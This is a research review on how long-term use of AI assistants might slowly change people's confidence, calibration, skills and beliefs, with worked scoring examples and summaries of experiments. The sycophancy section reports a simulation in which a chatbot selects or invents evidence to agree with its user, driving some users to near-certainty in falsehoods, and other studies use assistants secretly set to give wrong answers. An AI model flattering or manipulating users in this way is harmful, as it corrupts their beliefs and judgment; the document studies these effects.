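# Detecting slow changes in human judgment from long-term use of AI assistants

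## What slow drift in judgment means and how judgment is scored

Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude every working day to get answers and advice and to draft text. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether months or years of this use change how good people think they are, how sure they feel, how well they decide and what they believe. Each change might be too small to notice in any one conversation.

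Suppose an accountant starts using an AI assistant in January. By December, she asks it about most of her awkward cases, works faster, and feels more certain of her answers. Has her judgment drifted?

Drift means a lasting change, caused by accumulated AI use, in a person's self-assessment, confidence, decision quality or beliefs. The change can be for better or worse, so an accountant who gets better at knowing what she doesn't know has drifted too. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the change lasts and that AI use caused it.

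### Changes that are not drift

The accountant may feel sure of herself for ten minutes after reading a fluent answer and be back to normal by lunch. Most research on AI-assisted decisions concerns one-session effects like this. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that studies usually measure accuracy, reliance and trust straight after exposure, so they can't show whether anything persists. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "longitudinal effects" only for impacts that grow, or first appear, over longer periods. A single session can't show such growth, which could come from repetition, habit or lost practice.

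People also improve through ordinary learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve ordering puzzles in three phases over about an hour. Some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI, but only in the middle phase. The 75 people who never took a hint went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last.

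So even a person free of drift changes over time. To detect drift, we should compare the accountant in December with how she would have been in December had she never used the assistant, not with how she was in January. Nobody can observe that, so experiments approximate it with a randomly chosen group that goes without the assistant. In Wu and colleagues' randomised groups, the solving rate rose by 1.95 objects per minute where no AI was on offer and by 1.32 where hints were cheap. The gap was statistically weak (it passed only a lenient one-sided test), but it illustrates the pattern to watch for, in which everybody improves and any harm appears as a smaller improvement.

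Ageing also matters in studies that run for years. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, warn that a decline in task performance can look like a decline in self-insight. Someone who can no longer tell which name went with which face has no basis for being more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. Any study of AI users whose unaided skill falls risks the same confusion. People's goals also change over months because of age, personality and circumstance, even without AI use, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

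Delegation is harder to classify. If the accountant decides that depreciation schedules are a waste of her time and hands them all to the assistant, she has changed who does the work, but her judgment may be unchanged and the decision may be a good one. If her own skill at schedules then fades, that is drift in decision quality, even if she accepted it knowingly. If she says "I'd get a lot of these wrong now", her estimate of her own skill is accurate. It is more worrying if her skill fades and her estimate doesn't change.

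### What there is to measure

Self-assessment is a person's estimate of their own ability or score, such as "I probably got 80 of these 100 right." Confidence is the probability they give that a particular answer or decision is right. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured both. Participants worked through 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT available, rated their confidence on a slider after each problem, and estimated their total score at the end. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

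Both are useful because a single overall rating can be wrong for more than one reason. In *How to measure metacognition* (metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking), Fleming and Lau (2014) give the example of asking people to rate their memory from one to ten. A rating that is far too high might come from reluctance to admit a poor memory or from being unaware of it, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. An overall estimate can also be right by accident. Pournaghdali and colleagues describe a person who correctly believes she got 75% of the items right but is mistaken about which ones.

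Decision quality is how good a decision is by an outside standard. The standard was a known answer for Wu and colleagues' puzzles. Elsewhere it is an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, or an expert benchmark. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment with photographs of white blood cells, used the unanimous verdict of three specialists to determine which cells were blasts, the immature cells that can indicate cancer.

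Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. As Koch (2026) explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, someone who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments should be right on about 70% of them. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of right answers, when the difference is positive. It is a cruder measure than calibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the accountant gives 90% confidence to half her answers and 50% to the other half, and is right on 70% of each half, her mean confidence and her share of right answers are both 70%. Her overconfidence is then zero, although she is badly calibrated at both confidence levels.

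Her confidence in that example also gives no clue about which answers to check. Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can be good even when calibration is bad. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gives 90% to every answer she gets right and 80% to every answer she gets wrong, while being right only 60% of the time. She is very overconfident, but anyone who knew her habits could tell exactly which of her answers were right.

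Data from the blood-cell experiment show that calibration and resolution can change separately. Its 300 novices first judged the probability that each cell was a blast, and were told the correct answer each time. They then practised with predictions from an AI that was about 94% accurate, and finally judged new cells alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were less certain than its accuracy justified. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration error did not fall in the groups that saw a corrected, more certain version of the same predictions or only yes-or-no verdicts. As far as the experiment could tell, resolution and accuracy improved no more in the first group than in the others. The novices in the first group seem to have become more cautious in general without learning which cells called for caution. The test took place in the same session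 as the training, so nobody knows whether the habit lasted, but exposure to AI can evidently improve calibration.

### Scoring people with and without the assistant

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI available, and unassisted performance is how well they do without it. The two can differ greatly, and one predicts the other poorly.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied people with little skill at the board game Othello. One group of 111 played an endgame puzzle with a chat assistant, which the researchers had supplied with the best next move, and then played two similar puzzles alone. A comparison group of 100 never had AI. With the assistant, people finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, against 21.52 in the comparison group. When they played alone, their advantage was only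 a quarter of a disc, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 97 AI users who completed every round, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of about −0.31). People who asked outright for the next move also tended to play worse alone, though the researchers observed that behaviour and didn't assign it. The AI users still rated their success in the solo rounds higher than the comparison group rated theirs.

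Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they predicted people's final solo performance from their performance in the middle phase. Their predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for those who hadn't.

The unassisted score measures only part of the accountant's judgment. It leaves out her skill in deciding when to defer to the assistant and when to overrule it, which she now uses all day and which is itself a judgment about probabilities. The score also comes from a situation she may seldom meet.

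The assisted score has the opposite problem because, as Koch observes, assessments that permit AI measure a combination of AI capability and human judgment. The vendor will probably replace the model more than once in a year, so a person's assisted score could rise even if she does nothing differently. De Jong gives the example of a clinician who reviews AI-suggested diagnoses well all day but may no longer be developing the diagnostic reasoning that unaided practice would have required. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) fairly states that people are often more capable with AI, that they may be less capable alone, and that the field evidence for the second claim is still disputed. A study of drift therefore needs to measure both scores and keep them separate.

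### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution in one number. Let *f* be the confidence a person states in an answer, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

Brier score = the average of (*f* − *c*)²

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Statisticians call the score "strictly proper" because stating any probability other than the one you hold makes your expected score worse, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains. Researchers can therefore pay people based on their scores without giving them an incentive to misstate their confidence.

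In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are both calculated from answers grouped by stated confidence. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of right answers in each group, averaged over all the answers. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, averaged the same way. Outcome uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of right answers, and it is largest when *p* is one half. Real confidence ratings are scattered, so researchers usually sort them into bins, and the results then depend a little on where the bins begin and end.

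Fleming and Lau's overconfident woman is always more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. Her resolution is 0.24, the highest possible for someone who is right 60% of the time, and it cancels her outcome uncertainty, also 0.24. Her Brier score therefore equals her calibration error, 0.262. She is so overconfident that she would have scored better, at 0.24, by saying 60% to every question, even though that wouldn't have shown which answers to trust.

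The third term, outcome uncertainty, can mislead studies of drift. When people rate confidence in their own answers, this term depends on their accuracy, as Fleming and Lau point out. If a person's accuracy is already above one half and rises further, her Brier score improves even if she is no better at judging when she is right. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) similarly notes that a language model's lower Brier score may come from higher resolution rather than better calibration. The blood-cell experiment avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a cell was a blast, instead of the probability that the participant was right, and by making exactly half the cells blasts. This held the third term at 0.25 throughout.

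### Insight that allows for skill

Resolution also depends on skill. Someone who guesses at random between two options gets about half her answers right, but only by luck, so she can't tell which ones they are, however well she knows herself. As her skill rises, more of her correct answers come from knowledge, which her confidence can reflect. So if the accountant's unaided accuracy drops, her resolution may well drop too, even if she monitors herself as well as ever.

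Researchers usually use meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") to separate how well people judge their own answers from how skilled they are at the task. Signal detection theory, which models how people tell signals from noise, measures task skill as d′. Meta-d′ is the level of skill at which someone with perfect self-monitoring would give confidence ratings as informative as the person's own. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ adjusts for skill. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the evidence that went into her answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means it reflects 70% of that evidence.

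Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures on existing data. Plain meta-d′ rose steeply as tasks got easier, while the ratio removed most of that dependence and slightly overcorrected. But the ratio was unreliable from day to day. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, ratios for the same people on different days agreed at only 0.23 with 100 questions and 0.42 with 400, while agreement for average confidence stayed above 0.86. A year's change in one person's ratio would therefore be very hard to tell from day-to-day variation. Most of these measures also require two-option questions, which make up little of an accountant's work.

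### One user, one year, several verdicts

Suppose that in January the accountant answers 100 questions without AI, says she is 70% sure of each answer, and gets 70 right. In December she answers two more sets of equal difficulty, one with the assistant and one without. Within each set she gives every answer the same confidence.

| | January, without AI | December, with AI | December, without AI |
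|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 64 |
| Confidence in each answer | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0144 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.1275 | 0.2304 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.130 | 0.245 |

Her calibration has got slightly worse, but her employer, who sees the middle column, will say that she has improved. She gets 15 more questions right, and her Brier score has fallen from 0.210 to 0.130. All of that fall comes from lower outcome uncertainty, because she is right more often.

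Without the assistant, every score that changed has worsened. She gets six fewer questions right but is six points more confident, which together account for her 12 points of overconfidence. Her Brier score has worsened by about 0.035, roughly 0.020 from lost accuracy and 0.014 from misplaced confidence. If she had lowered her confidence to 64%, she would have scored 0.230 and been perfectly calibrated, though less skilled than before.

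Resolution is zero in every column, because she never gives one answer more confidence than another. With the assistant, she is 90% confident in each of her 15 wrong answers and each of her 85 right ones, so a colleague checking her work couldn't use her confidence to decide which answers to check first.

The table also leaves out her January score with the assistant. Comparing 85 with 70 therefore combines the assistant's immediate help with any change in her over the year. If she would have scored 85 with the assistant on her first day, her assisted accuracy didn't improve over the year, and if she would have scored 88, she has got worse at working with it. The figures also don't establish that the assistant caused the fall from 70 to 64. On 100 questions, a fall of that size could easily be chance, and without comparable people who didn't use the assistant, we can't tell what else affected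 her score during the year.

### Beliefs without an answer key

Suppose the accountant also talks politics with the assistant, and over the year her support for a wealth tax rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale. Calibration, resolution and the Brier score can be used for some of the beliefs behind that shift, such as how much revenue a past tax raised, but not for her support itself, because it has no right answer to score against.

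For beliefs like this, Mitchell and colleagues point to value scales, which are questionnaires that record a person's moral, political and ideological views without marking them right or wrong. By repeating the questionnaire, researchers can establish how far and in which direction a person has moved, whether similar people without the assistant moved the same way, and how long the change lasts. Group averages can hide these changes. If half of all users move up ten points and the other half move down ten, the average change is zero even though every user's views have changed.

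Even a large, lasting shift in a user's judgment may come from hearing a good argument, so it isn't a harm in itself. To find out whether the assistant persuaded the user fairly, researchers would have to examine the conversations as well as the user's scores, and check, for instance, whether the assistant's facts were accurate and whether it left out the other side's case.

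## How small effects could add up, fade or level off

The accountant uses her assistant in several hundred separate sessions over a year. Her judgment can drift only if a session affects it and enough of that effect remains when the next session begins. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, but there are also good reasons why it might not.

### Routes from single uses to lasting change

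Skills fade when people stop using them. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) applies this to people who are still doing their jobs. A radiologist with an AI assistant still reads scans all day but no longer practices the parts of the skill that the assistant has taken over. She may not notice the loss because her results stay good. The evidence comes mostly from older automation. Pilots who had flown mainly on autopilot were rusty but largely competent at the controls, but they were much worse at keeping track of the plane's position and the next steps. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this loss (deskilling) from never acquiring a skill because AI did the work (never-skilling) and from learning the AI's mistakes (mis-skilling).

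Fluent answers may also remove the feeling of difficulty. When the accountant struggles with a depreciation schedule, she learns that she doesn't fully understand it. If she gets a ready-made answer, she doesn't struggle and so doesn't learn this. Koch cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

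Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, propose a related effect on effort. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking the assistant again becomes more tempting. In the largest of their three experiments, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with a chat assistant at first. On three final problems without it, the former AI users solved 71% and the comparison group 77%. In the other two experiments, the former AI users also skipped noticeably more problems. This explanation is a conjecture, and the researchers tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

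Users could also start taking credit for the AI's work. The essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues that they gradually stop distinguishing between their own ideas that the assistant refined and ideas that the assistant supplied. They would then rate their own ability more highly even if their skill stayed the same.

People may also copy the AI's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes from personal profiles, first alone, then with an AI whose confidence averaged about 80%, then alone again. The gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while they worked with it, and was still 0.30 smaller afterwards. About 70% of the shift remained, though only for the rest of the session. The AI didn't raise everyone's confidence, since some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. But accuracy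 stayed near 64%, so moving towards 80% made most participants more overconfident. Among people told after each question whether they had been right, no reliable shift remained in the last stage.

Finally, an assistant may keep agreeing with or flattering its user, a tendency called sycophancy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which sycophancy reinforces a delusion through small shifts that compound over many sessions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a loop. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, receives a piece of evidence from the chatbot, and updates her belief by the rules of probability. A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever evidence best supports what she has just said, and may invent it.

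Over 100 rounds, the simulated users split into two groups, one nearly certain of the truth and the other of the falsehood. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts, or warning the user about sycophancy, made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The simulated users heard only from the chatbot, whereas the accountant also talks to colleagues and reads newspapers.

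### What pushes the other way

People can also learn from an assistant's answers. In the Othello study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people whose assistant explained the position tended to play better alone afterwards. Wu and colleagues found larger gains among people who kept working on their puzzles themselves while AI was available. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, people who said they had asked mainly for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, about the same as the comparison group, while those who said they had asked mainly for answers solved 65%. These participants chose how to use the assistant, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

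Gains from learning can last. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (2026) reports that trainees kept an estimated 60% to 76% of their improvement after a year, depending on the measure.

Users might also grow sceptical as they notice mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for assigned answers. In one experiment, the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that was always wrong won 56% of its disagreements with them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Without such feedback, a consistently wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, and a consistently right one did no better. Users therefore seem to need an outside way to check answers before they become sceptical.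 The accountant gets such a check when the tax office rejects a return, but rarely when she asks for career advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group rated their chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, which also suggests that scepticism doesn't grow automatically.

Between sessions with an assistant, people solve problems alone and talk to others, which may undo some of the change in their judgment. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (Berggren and Flake, 2026) discusses several ways effects shrink over time, including habituation, where people respond less to something the more often they meet it. Habituation can also weaken safeguards. De Jong warns that users may learn to click through prompts that ask them to reflect.

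Berggren and Flake also criticise a popular argument for taking small effects seriously. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in single at-bats, although it matters greatly over a career. Berggren and Flake point out that Abelson defined skill as the player's true batting average, so over the long run he was predicting batting average from itself. AI use, however, is not a measure of judgment, which also depends on education, temperament and other stable influences that don't average out. AI use might therefore explain no more of the differences between people over a year than on a single day, and possibly less.

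### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch combines several of the harmful routes in a model called "metacognitive decoupling", which distinguishes a person's output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability. These are more closely linked when people work without tools, since a novice's essay usually shows the writer's inexperience. With an assistant, output improves far more than understanding. People then judge their ability by the output, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. The accountant in December fits this pattern. She gets 85 answers right with the assistant and 64 without it, but is 76% confident when working alone.

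Koch expects the separation to be smaller for people with independent evidence of their ability, such as experts or people who get outside feedback. Explanations that show how the user's reasoning differs from the AI's should improve calibration, while explanations that are merely fluent should mostly raise confidence.

The model is a synthesis of earlier studies, not a test, and many of those studies cover only part of it, such as reliance or lost learning. Its prediction about calibration is hard to refute because it allows calibration either to worsen or to stay the same. It also gives no rate of change, so all four quantities could separate during a morning's work and come back together by the evening. We can't draw conclusions about drift without knowing how much of the change lasts.

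### A minimal model of accumulation

Suppose each week's AI use adds a push *d*, and a share *r* of existing drift survives from one week to the next. Then:

drift next week = *r* × drift this week + *d*

Starting from zero, drift after *n* weeks is *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). If *r* is below 1, drift levels off at *d*/(1 − *r*), where the amount that fades each week equals the amount new use adds. The table shows drift in standard deviations for a weekly push (*d*) of 0.05, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

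| Weeks of use | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 52 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| Plateau | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |

Researchers can't distinguish between these futures with a one-week study. After three weeks, the effect will have reached 88% of its plateau if *r* is 0.5 but only 27% if *r* is 0.9, and researchers can't determine which from the final measurement alone.

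For lost skill, *r* can be roughly estimated from a curve that Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted to the trend from an earlier meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills. The half-life was about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 for physical ones, and 48 days corresponds to a weekly *r* of about 0.90. But that figure describes how quickly a skill erodes when it isn't used at all. Practice may restore the skill at a different rate, and copied confidence or a changed belief may fade at yet another.

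How strongly an assistant affects a person's judgment may also depend on how far that judgment has already drifted. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that using AI on just two tasks made people more likely to use it on later ones. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had the assistant give a full answer on one item tended to do so again on the next, although feedback about their own thinking weakened the habit.

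If each unit of drift adds *k* to the next week's push, *r* becomes *r* + *k*. With *r* at 0.9, a *k* of 0.05 doubles the plateau to 1.00, and a *k* of 0.10 removes the plateau. If drift instead provokes resistance, so that *k* is −0.10, the plateau falls to 0.25. A feedback effect too small to notice in a short trial could therefore determine whether the eventual drift is modest or very large.

Krakauer's model has a tipping point. Users gain competence from the steps they do themselves and lose it on the steps they hand over, and they hand over more once their competence falls below a threshold. As a result, two people with the same tool can end up with one skilled and the other dependent. In the simulations, a well-trained user stays skilled until the tool's availability passes about 87% of its maximum, but once the skill has collapsed, it returns only when availability drops below about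 38%. These percentages depend on parameters Krakauer chose, and Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that allows both decline and improvement, and it describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis.

### What each account predicts

The routes lead to different expectations about dose, stopping, new tasks and expertise. The predictions below are derived from the mechanisms and aren't findings.

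| Route | More use | After stopping | New tasks | Novices and experts | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Loss grows with the share of work handed over | Practice slowly restores skill | Loss stays near the unused skill | Experts lose skill, novices fail to gain it | People who delegate heavily for months keep their unaided skill |
| Lost feeling of difficulty | Grows with ready-made answers | Fades after some work alone | Spreads to other effortful tasks | Stronger in novices | Unaided work feels no harder after months of use |
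| Credit for the AI's work | Grows with work of unclear authorship | Lasts until an unaided test corrects it | Spreads across the field | Stronger in novices | People who know which ideas were theirs overrate themselves just as much |
| Copied confidence | Stops at the AI's own confidence | Fades faster with feedback | Spreads to similar judgments | Little difference by skill | People surer than the AI become surer still |
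| Repeated agreement | Users' views move further apart | Lasts until other evidence arrives | Stays near the topics discussed | Depends on prior belief more than skill | Views don't move towards what users first said |
| Learning from answers | Unaided skill rises | Much of the gain remains | Spreads to related problems | Novices gain most | Only assisted scores rise |
| Growing scepticism | Reliance falls as users notice errors | Distrust remains for a while | Spreads to similar advice | Experts notice more errors | Trust rises despite errors that users have seen |

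Researchers need to measure exposure to AI carefully, because the number of questions a person asks can be misleading. If judgment weakens through lack of practice, an accountant who asks 100 questions a day but drafts her own answer first should lose little, even though usage logs would show her as a heavy user. If people copy the AI's confidence, the number of questions matters less than how confident the AI sounds.

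Years of experience are an equally poor measure of expertise. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may still be a novice at a particular kind of case. In Krakauer's model, earlier skill protects only users who can reconstruct how the tool works. Li, Yang and colleagues found no link between people's accuracy and how closely their confidence matched the AI's, so the table lists skill as likely to give little protection on that route.

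If people recover between sessions, the effect should shrink during any break from AI, and an effect that was just as large after a month's break would count against recovery. In the minimal model, doubling the weekly push doubles the plateau without changing how long drift takes to approach it. Drift that kept growing by the same amount every week for a year would contradict a low *r*. Krakauer's tipping point would be less plausible if people who had lost a skill regained it as soon as their access to AI returned to its earlier level. Decoupling would be less plausible if people's self-assessments followed their unaided scores even when they had no outside feedback and their AI-assisted output was much better.

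### The social media analogy

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use existing research on repeated exposure to social media to argue that approving each of an assistant's replies separately can't establish that months of use are safe. Every post in a feed can be acceptable even if the feed shows a person only one side of an argument. The same could happen if an assistant gave the accountant a reasonable but one-sided answer about the wealth tax every week.

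Small effects could also add up through reinforcing spirals, in which people's views influence what they read and what they read then influences their views. Similarly, an assistant's earlier answers may shape a user's later questions, so those questions aren't independent evidence of what the user originally wanted. Effects also vary between people. In one study of adolescents, the association between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and close to zero for the rest.

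Li, Jiang and Liu hypothesize that conversation strengthens the feedback loop between user and system. A social media feed learns from clicks and mostly selects existing posts, while an assistant can respond to a user's stated objection, write a new argument and, if memory is on, use information stored from earlier sessions. They treat social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate, not as proof of harm.

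The analogy is weakest for the effects of social media that depend on other people. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research in which users expressed more moral outrage after receiving positive feedback for it, and adapted to the norms of their networks. A private conversation with an assistant has no such audience. People also often come to an assistant with a task to finish, and may soon find out whether its answer worked. Even where the two technologies are alike, researchers can't use social media research to estimate *r* or *d* for an assistant.

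A feed also doesn't usually do its reader's work, so comparing AI assistants to feeds tells us little about lost practice. Satellite navigation is a closer comparison. Krakauer cites a study in which habitual users' spatial memory declined more over three years the more they used it, although the heavier users hadn't started with a poorer sense of direction.

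## Single-session experiments on confidence after AI help

Most experiments on AI and self-judgment last an hour or less. Researchers randomly give some participants an AI assistant, ask everyone the same questions, score the answers, and ask people how sure they are of each answer or how many they think they got right. The difference between the groups is the effect of having the assistant for that session. From these experiments, we can learn something about the push *d* in the minimal model, but almost nothing about the surviving share *r*.

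Random assignment matters because people who ask an AI for help already differ in how sure they feel from people who don't. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, and asked how confident they were before and after each plan. In one study, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI's advice. Those who looked at it became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. In another study, the researchers randomly decided which of 300 other people would receive the advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI, an effect on self-confidence that didn't appear when people chose for themselves.

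Some of that confidence was misplaced. The researchers had removed an important step from the AI's plans, and people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step.

Higher confidence after AI help could involve any of three mistakes. Suppose the accountant answers 20 tax questions with her assistant and gets 14 right. She may think she got 18 right, be certain of an answer that the assistant made up, or believe she would have got 13 right without it when she would have got 9. Evidence for one of these mistakes is easy to confuse with evidence for the others.

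Her mistake about what she could do alone is the most relevant to drift, because it is a belief about herself that affects whether she checks the assistant's work and what she takes on when the assistant is unavailable. Her overestimate of the assisted score is partly a belief about the assistant. Her trust in the made-up answer is a single error, unless she keeps remembering it as fact or gets used to not checking.

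### Overestimating an assisted score

In the first of their two studies, Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores on law-school logic problems by about four points. The study had no group without AI, so the researchers compared its 246 participants with 3,543 people from earlier research, who had averaged 9.45 out of 20 on their own. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the upward bias in the AI users' estimates was about twice that of the earlier sample.

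For the second study, the researchers recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Own estimate of score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

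People with and without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by nearly the same amount, about four points. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 correct answers, and people using it estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so they accounted for its help almost exactly. The claim that AI makes people overestimate themselves more therefore depends on the first study's borrowed comparison group. The difference disappears when the comparison group does the same task under the same incentives.

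If we treat the confidence ratings as probabilities, overconfidence was lower with ChatGPT (roughly 18 points, against 27 without it) because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. This is a loose reading, since the slider ran only from "unsure" to "certain". Resolution, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was poor in both groups. If you picked one of a person's right answers and one of their wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where 50% is chance.

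The second comparison has weaknesses too. The researchers don't say that they assigned people to the groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. These uneven exclusions could have shifted the averages.

Without AI, weak performers overestimated their scores much more than strong ones, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the difference in overestimation between the lowest- and highest-scoring quarters was about half as large (0.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 without AI).

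This is more likely to have happened because people submitted similar AI-assisted work than because weaker people knew themselves better. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on these problems, and its users' scores clustered around 14. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. When everyone hands in similar work, a person's own skill has little to do with either the score or the error in estimating it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the AI may have left people equally skilled and equally unaware. An employer who saw only assisted scores would have trouble identifying the people who most overrate their own reasoning.

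In both studies, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2). This may not reflect an effect of long experience with AI, because participants rated their own understanding, and people who overrate their skill at logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI.

### Trusting a wrong answer

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell blind trust from sensible delegation, because following a good assistant's advice is usually the right choice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) addressed this by using questions that the assistant, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the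 animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In three of the experiments, the researchers told half the participants that they would earn 10 cents for each right answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gain nor lose by declining.

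| Experiment | People | How advice appeared | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request, prerecorded | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request, prerecorded | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, prerecorded | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

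Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without AI, people who weren't playing for money were on average 30% confident and 28% right, so they were barely overconfident. With AI, they were 76% confident and 10% right. Among people playing for money, confidence rose from 38% without AI to 74% with it, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 17%.

The fall in right answers means that some people must have dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out. If everyone had used the advice only when they had no idea, they would have swapped "I don't know" for a wrong answer and kept the answers they knew.

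Money made people somewhat more careful. With money at stake, they asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions in experiment 2, rather than 5.4. In experiment 4, where they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, their share of right answers rose from 7% to 14%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no reliable sign of this in the three experiments that tested it. People evidently kept some ability to override the AI and used it more when errors cost them money, although ten cents a question was far too little to restore the old rate of "I don't know".

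In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also raised their confidence, even when the answer was wrong.

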